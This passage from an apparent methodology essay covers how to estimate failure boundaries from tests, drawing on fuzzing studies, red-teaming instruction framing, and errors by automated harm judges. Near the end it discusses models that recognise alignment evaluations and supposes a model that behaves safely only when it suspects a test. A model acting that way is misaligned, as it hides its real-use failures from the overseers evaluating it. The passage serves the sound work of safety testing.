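Even the best of the three is off by more than a factor of ten, although in the cautious direction. Some researchers hope that testers can wait for adaptive bias to fade, which they expect once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They intend to run greybox and blackbox fuzzers on the same programs, and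 to use artificial programs whose reachable code is known. They note that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a campaign.

### Forecasting a maximum while the search improves

Extreme value methods are vulnerable to the same bias. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, applied them to a fuzzer that looks for timing leaks. The fuzzer searches for two secrets, such as two passwords, that make a program do very different amounts of work, because an attacker who can measure the difference may be able to infer the secret. Baez and colleagues use the largest differences found so far to forecast the largest one that a longer search would find. They assume that the search has already become stationary, meaning that later steps follow the same distribution as earlier ones.

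Their worked example is a password check in a Java library. They fitted the tail after 3,226 steps, when the largest difference was 69 instructions and only 13 values lay above their threshold.

| Steps ahead | Largest difference found | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 43.3 | 36.3–50.3 |
| 2,000 | 84 | 50.3 | 38.9–61.6 |
| 5,000 | 96 | 59.4 | 42.4–76.4 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 66.3 | 45.1–87.6 |
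| 20,000 | 96 | 73.3 | 47.7–98.9 |

Every forecast was 24% to 48% too low, and in the first four rows the whole interval lay below the difference the search found. The paper gives a much smaller error for the last row because it compares 96 with the upper end of the interval. A search that keeps improving would produce this pattern, though 13 values are also very few for fitting a tail.

Overall, Baez and colleagues report that their extrapolations do not underestimate the worst case and overestimate it by 33% to 207%. That seems inconsistent with the forecasts in this example unless they are again using the upper end of the interval. The upper end is a sensible choice for a tester who wants a safe limit, but it was too low here in four cases out of five.

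### Inputs that nobody tries

Testers can correct for uneven sampling if they know how uneven it was. If their tests reach a region a tenth as often as real use does, they can count each failure there ten times. But they have no results to reweight in a region they never test, so the estimated failure boundary can't extend into it.

Passed tests beyond the outermost failure are evidence that the failure region ends between them. For example, the gripper held the object in tests at 0.47 and above, which is evidence that its failure region ends below 0.47. If the outermost failure in some direction is also the outermost test, the estimate is only a lower limit on how far the failure region extends in that direction.

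What human or AI red-teamers try depends partly on their instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single open-ended sentence to several hundred words of rules and strategies. Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may give red-teamers almost entirely different instructions.

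They then measured how much this matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks. They used the same attacker, method of refining prompts and judge throughout.

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the harm and the model. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they asked for steps to make a particular poison. The attacker could use the broad wording to drift towards requests that the model guards against less well. Across all five models, attacks seeking psychological harm succeeded most often with the most detailed instructions (22.7%) and least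 often with instructions of medium detail (16.0%).

Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These two results are weaker evidence, because the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which also differ in other ways. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, the kind of harm named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as which model was attacked. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

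The experiment used no human red-teamers, and success rates do not show where the prompts fell in the input space. But it supports Feffer and colleagues' practical conclusion that a red-teaming exercise cannot rule out harms its instructions did not cover. They recommend that every red-teaming report disclose the instructions, or at least describe them.

A direct way to check the sampling assumptions is to have a second team test the model with different instructions. Suppose we estimate from the vertex count of the first team's failures that 4% of future failures will fall outside their convex hull, but 40% of the second team's failures do. The estimate may have been accurate for more prompts like the first team's, but the two teams were drawing from different distributions.

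### False failures beyond the edge

A judge that wrongly records a failure can push the estimate outwards, and this error gets worse with more tests. Suppose the true edge is at 0.40, the gripper's testers draw friction values uniformly between 0 and 1, and the drop sensor has a 1% chance of reporting a drop when the gripper held.

| Tests | Chance of at least one false drop | Average highest drop, perfect sensor | Average highest drop, 1% false drops |
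|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 45% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.40 | 0.99 |

False drops have little effect with ten tests, but 1,000 tests produce about six, spread evenly between 0.40 and 1, and the highest is at 0.90 on average. As the number of tests grows, the estimate approaches the end of the tested range instead of the edge. Corrections that add a margin to the largest value increase the error. Excluding the top few values helps only if the number excluded grows with the sample, since 10,000 tests produce about 60 false drops.

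Missed failures harm the estimate less if they occur at random. If a sensor overlooks a tenth of the real drops, the testers have a tenth less data, and the highest recorded drop is slightly further from the edge. Misses concentrated on one kind of input are more serious because they can leave a whole part of the failure region off the map.

A false-failure rate of 1% is realistic, even optimistic, for language models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same responses to eight automatic judges that red-teaming researchers commonly use. One member of the team also labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and counted 48 as harmful. The last column below shows the share of each judge's recorded failures that the human did not count as harmful.

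| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | False failures, of 992 | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 (2.7%) | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 (2.0%) | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 (0.6%) | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 (4.5%) | 78% |

Real failures were rare in this test, so mislabeling even a small fraction of the harmless responses produced a large share of the recorded failures. The human labels come from one person, and some disagreements reflect different ideas of harm rather than mistakes. Refusal matching, for instance, counts an obvious joke as a failure because it contains no refusal.

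The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of requests. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. They may have been flagged because they mentioned the weapon while declining to help. A failure map based on these labels would show failures where the model had refused. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful responses from the same model, 14 of them to requests for misinformation, so a map based on it would omit most of the region where the model fails on such requests.

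Such errors can reverse a comparison. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The threshold also matters. For one judge that scores responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Published success rates can therefore differ because of the judge, the threshold or the instructions, even if the models do not differ.

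When estimating the edge, the remedy that takes the least work is to check the recorded failures by hand, starting with the outermost. In the example with 1,000 tests, all six false drops lie above the real ones, so a person reaches the first real drop after about seven checks. Running the same judge again is less useful because it may repeat its mistake. Disagreements among several different judges help identify which responses to check. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

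The passed tests also help locate the gripper's edge. The sensor reports a drop in 1% of tests above the edge and in nearly all tests below it, so the jump at 0.40 is easy to see even though the largest value with a reported drop is useless as an estimate. On a fragmented failure map, a judge's mistakes are hard to tell from real isolated failures, particularly if each cell keeps only the worst score from many tests.

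Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose a prompt has a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the judge has a false-failure rate of 1%. The judge will record failures in about 2% of responses to this prompt and 1% of responses to a completely safe one. To tell the two prompts apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction, a tester needs about 1,600 responses per prompt, even if the tester knows the judge's error rate exactly.

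### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike a gripper, a language model may detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But suppose a model never responded harmfully when it suspected a test, and suspected one at random in 96% of test runs. A prompt that produces a harmful response 10% of the time in real use would then do so in only 0.4% of tests. Collecting more responses would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. The 95% interval would run from about 0.28% to 0.52% with 10,000 responses, and from about 0.39% to 0.41% with a million.

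More samples reduce only the error from running some of the possible tests instead of all of them. If the model behaves differently when tested, even running every possible test would give the wrong answer. In this example, no prompt could fail in more than 4% of tests, so with a failure boundary at an elicitation probability of 5%, the failure region would look empty. The tester could not detect this error from the data, just as hidden gradients can't be detected when every sampled gradient is zero.

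Running more tests can help a little when a single failure is enough to change the estimate, as it is when estimating the largest failing value. If the model fails to recognise a random 4% of tests as tests, running 25 times as many gives as many unrecognised tests as the number originally planned. More tests do not help if the model recognises every test of a certain kind, such as all those about weapons, because that part of the failure region then yields no failures.

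The error usually makes the failure region look too small, but it could also make the region look too large. A model that treats a scenario as fictional might treat as harmless an action that it would refuse to carry out for real.

A tester can compare runs in which the model mentions a possible test with runs in which it does not. This comparison is weak because the two groups may contain different kinds of prompt and a model can suspect a test without saying so. It is better to give the model the same task in artificial and realistic forms, or to compare the test results with a monitored sample of real use. If the model fails on similar requests ten times as often in real use, the tester should not rely on the boundary estimated from the tests, even if its interval is narrow.

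### Boundaries that move

Updating a model may move its failure boundary in either direction. Pooling test results from before and after the update then causes different errors depending on which way the boundary moved.

If new fingers lower the gripper's threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 and the testers keep their old results, an earlier drop at 0.39 still sets the estimate, which will stay too high however many new tests they add. Now suppose the fingers wear smooth and the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The testers have 900 failures from before the change and nine from after it. On average, the highest of the nine is at 0.36, and the right correction for nine failures would add 0.04. The correction for all 909 failures adds only 0.0004. The old failures are genuine, but counting them makes the testers far too confident in the estimate, because only the nine new failures could have occurred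 above 0.30.

Testers can detect a change by keeping pairs of inputs that lie close together on opposite sides of the old boundary and rerunning them after every update. If the gripper still drops an object at 0.38 and holds one at 0.42, its boundary is still between those values. A language model needs many such pairs because its boundary can move for one kind of request and not for another. Testers also need several responses to each prompt, because a single changed answer may be due to chance. If the boundary has moved, testers can still use the earlier failures as starting points for new tests, but they should no longer count them in the sample.

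New kinds of input cause a different problem. If the gripper has handled only dry objects, the edge at 0.40 was estimated only for dry objects. Wetness did not vary in those tests, so they all lie in one thin slice of the larger input space that includes wet objects. The same happens when a developer lets a language model read images or use tools that it did not have during testing.

The upper limit of 0.57% after 520 clean prompts applies only to prompts like those in the test. If 2% of the inputs in real use are of a new, untested kind, the model might fail on all of them. The upper limit for real use is then 0.98 × 0.57% + 2%, or about 2.6%, and the untested inputs account for almost four fifths of it. A second clean run of 520 prompts of the old kind would lower the limit only to about 2.3%, while 300 clean tests of the new kind would lower it to about 0.6%.
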